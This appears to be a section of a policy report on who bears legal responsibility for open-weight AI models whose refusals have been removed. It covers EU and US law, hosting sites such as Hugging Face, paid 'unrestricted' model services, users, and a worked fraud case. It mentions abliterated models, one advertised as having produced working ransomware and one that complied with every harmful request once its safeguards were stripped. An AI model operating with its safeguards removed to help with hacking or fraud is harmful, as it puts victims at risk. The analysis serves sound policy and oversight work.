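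The Commission has started with distributors, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026), a Romanian report. People can also complain to the authorities or go straight to court. The Commission's questions put pressure on the few companies through which most casual users find such apps, but not on the forums where people trade models for free.

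### Sites that store models

A site such as Hugging Face has few legal duties for the models it hosts. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer that uploads it, not the site. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host until it knows that it is storing something illegal, after which the host must act quickly. An unguarded language model is not illegal in itself, so this duty usually doesn't apply. The Product Liability Directive can make online marketplaces liable if they fail to name the company behind a defective product within a month, but only if they let consumers buy from traders, which excludes free downloads from hobbyists.

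In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A site that only stores other people's weights has a good claim to this protection, though courts haven't settled whether it covers AI models. Section 230 doesn't protect sites from federal criminal prosecution, and some courts have allowed lawsuits over a service's own design. If Hugging Face promoted a model or ran it for users, its claim to protection would be weaker.

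The most important rules for these sites are therefore the ones they write themselves. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code, Stokel-Walker reports. Because the policy depends on what a model was designed to do, someone who removes a model's refusals can say, often truthfully, that they designed it for novelists or security testers.

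In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the site still hosted another unguarded version of GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which people could download after accepting some conditions. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 copy "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said its makers had tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others.

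If the policy is applied as written, Hugging Face should remove any file whose page advertises that it can write ransomware. It can find these files by searching its own pages, without testing the models. Uploaders could easily evade a rule based on descriptions by changing the name and keeping the same file. The rule would still make such files harder for criminals to find and keep uploaders from freely advertising to them.

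A rule removing every unguarded model would also remove the many that people use for fiction or research, and mirror sites would soon host the rest. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available. A site could also sort models by ability. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safety restrictions were removed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the result is specific enough to show why a model that capable might call for identity checks when a three-billion-weight storytelling model doesn't.

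Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, argues that Hugging Face should do more. He says determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may strengthen such demands, since a very rich company will own the site.

### Services that run unguarded models

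A paid service has far more control than a site that stores files, because every request passes through its machines.

Abliteration.ai sells access to altered versions of open-weight models, including GLM-5.3. On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't". It markets the service to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Customers write the rules by which the service allows, refuses, rewrites, censors or escalates each request. The service can send a record of each decision to the customer's logging system, and the company advertises that the service itself keeps nothing by default.

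These controls protect a business from its own staff and users. A bank's security team can use them to block employee requests that fall outside the job. They don't stop a customer with criminal aims, because the customer sets them. The company said it was working on ways to prevent violence, but it had no robust identity checks when SC Media described its launch. Its co-founder, who gave the name Devon, said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible".

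A hosted service that keeps no records makes sense for a hospital or a security firm with secrets to protect, but it gives up its main safety advantage over a downloaded model, which is that someone can find out what went wrong. A service could protect secrets and still allow some investigation by checking who its customers are at the start and keeping records only for those it has not checked.

Such a service is also the easiest party in the chain to hold liable. If it has European customers, the open-source exclusion in the European directive won't protect it, because it sells software commercially, and removing the refusals probably makes it a manufacturer. In the United States it would struggle to rely on Section 230, since its own machines generate the text and no other person wrote it. Porcaro's proposal would make it pay for harm its customers cause, however careful it had been.

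### Users

Fraud, hacking and making child abuse images are crimes with or without AI, so users who commit them already bear the heaviest legal responsibility, and nobody in this dispute proposes reducing it.

AI-specific law adds little. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal activity, so private individuals who make sexual images of others are mainly subject to national criminal law. The new ban does apply to a business that uses a system for that purpose.

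The table sums up the position in early December 2026. The last column includes demands from commentators as well as bills.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it owes now | What people propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training, refusals, the decision to publish | What a modified copy can do, if it tests one | EU: copyright and data summary; safety work above the systemic-risk line; no-fault liability for some injuries from December 9. US: reasonable care, and reports in some states | Mandatory tests before release; strict liability with insurance |
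| Modifier | Which refusals to remove, how to advertise the result | The altered model's behaviour | Almost nothing under the AI Act; no-fault liability in the EU if it supplies commercially; reasonable care in the US | Liability for intent or negligence, in the Rhode Island and New York bills |
| Site that stores models | Which files stay up | Descriptions and uploaders | Action on illegal files it knows about; its own policy | Consistent enforcement, and limits on the strongest models |
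| Service that runs models | Filters, records, customer checks | Every request, if it keeps them | The same EU liability as a manufacturer; the ban on sexual images | Strict liability shared with the user |
| User | The request and what follows | Their own purpose | Full criminal and civil liability | Better enforcement |

### Who pays for one fraud

Suppose a retired man in Dublin loses €30,000 to someone in another country who poses as his grandson's lawyer. The fraudster wrote the messages with an unguarded model on a laptop. Someone known only by a username had made that model by removing the refusals from a large company's open-weight model, then shared it for free on a download site.

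The fraudster owes the man all of the money, but the man can recover it only if the police identify the fraudster, the other country cooperates, and the money is somewhere a court can reach it. In most frauds of this kind, at least one of those conditions is not met.

The modifier may be easier to find, since the download site might hold an email address that a court could order it to disclose, but a lawsuit would still have almost no chance. The modification is too small to make the modifier a provider under the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity, and it doesn't cover money lost to a scam. The man could sue for negligence, but he would have to prove that the fraudster used this file. Casper and colleagues list tracing models and their uses among the field's open problems.

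The victim would also have to show that the fraud would have failed without the model, which is the question of marginal risk applied to a single case. That would be hard to prove in court because the scam is older than language models, and a guarded model would probably also have drafted a polite letter from a lawyer. Added risk is hard to measure across society for the same reason.

The download site is protected from liability unless it knew of something illegal. Only the original developer is both easy to find and able to pay, but the model it published refused harmful requests, and the directive doesn't cover this kind of loss. If the Commission fined the developer under the AI Act for a different failing, the man in Dublin would not receive the money.

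His position improves if the fraudster used a paid service. The service has a business to protect and probably a payment record that could help identify its customer. If it ignored obvious signs of fraud, he has some basis for a negligence claim, though a service that kept no record of requests could say that it saw no signs. Under Porcaro's rule, the service would owe the full €30,000 if a court accepted that the rule covers financial loss. It could then try to recover the money from the fraudster.

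The party most likely to pay for harm done with a model may have had nothing to do with the model. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster's British account, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Such a rule applies whether the fraudster used an unguarded model or a telephone, and it puts the cost on firms that can see the payment and sometimes stop it. It could not help someone whose photograph a stranger had turned into a sexual image, because that harm involves no payment for which a bank could be held responsible.
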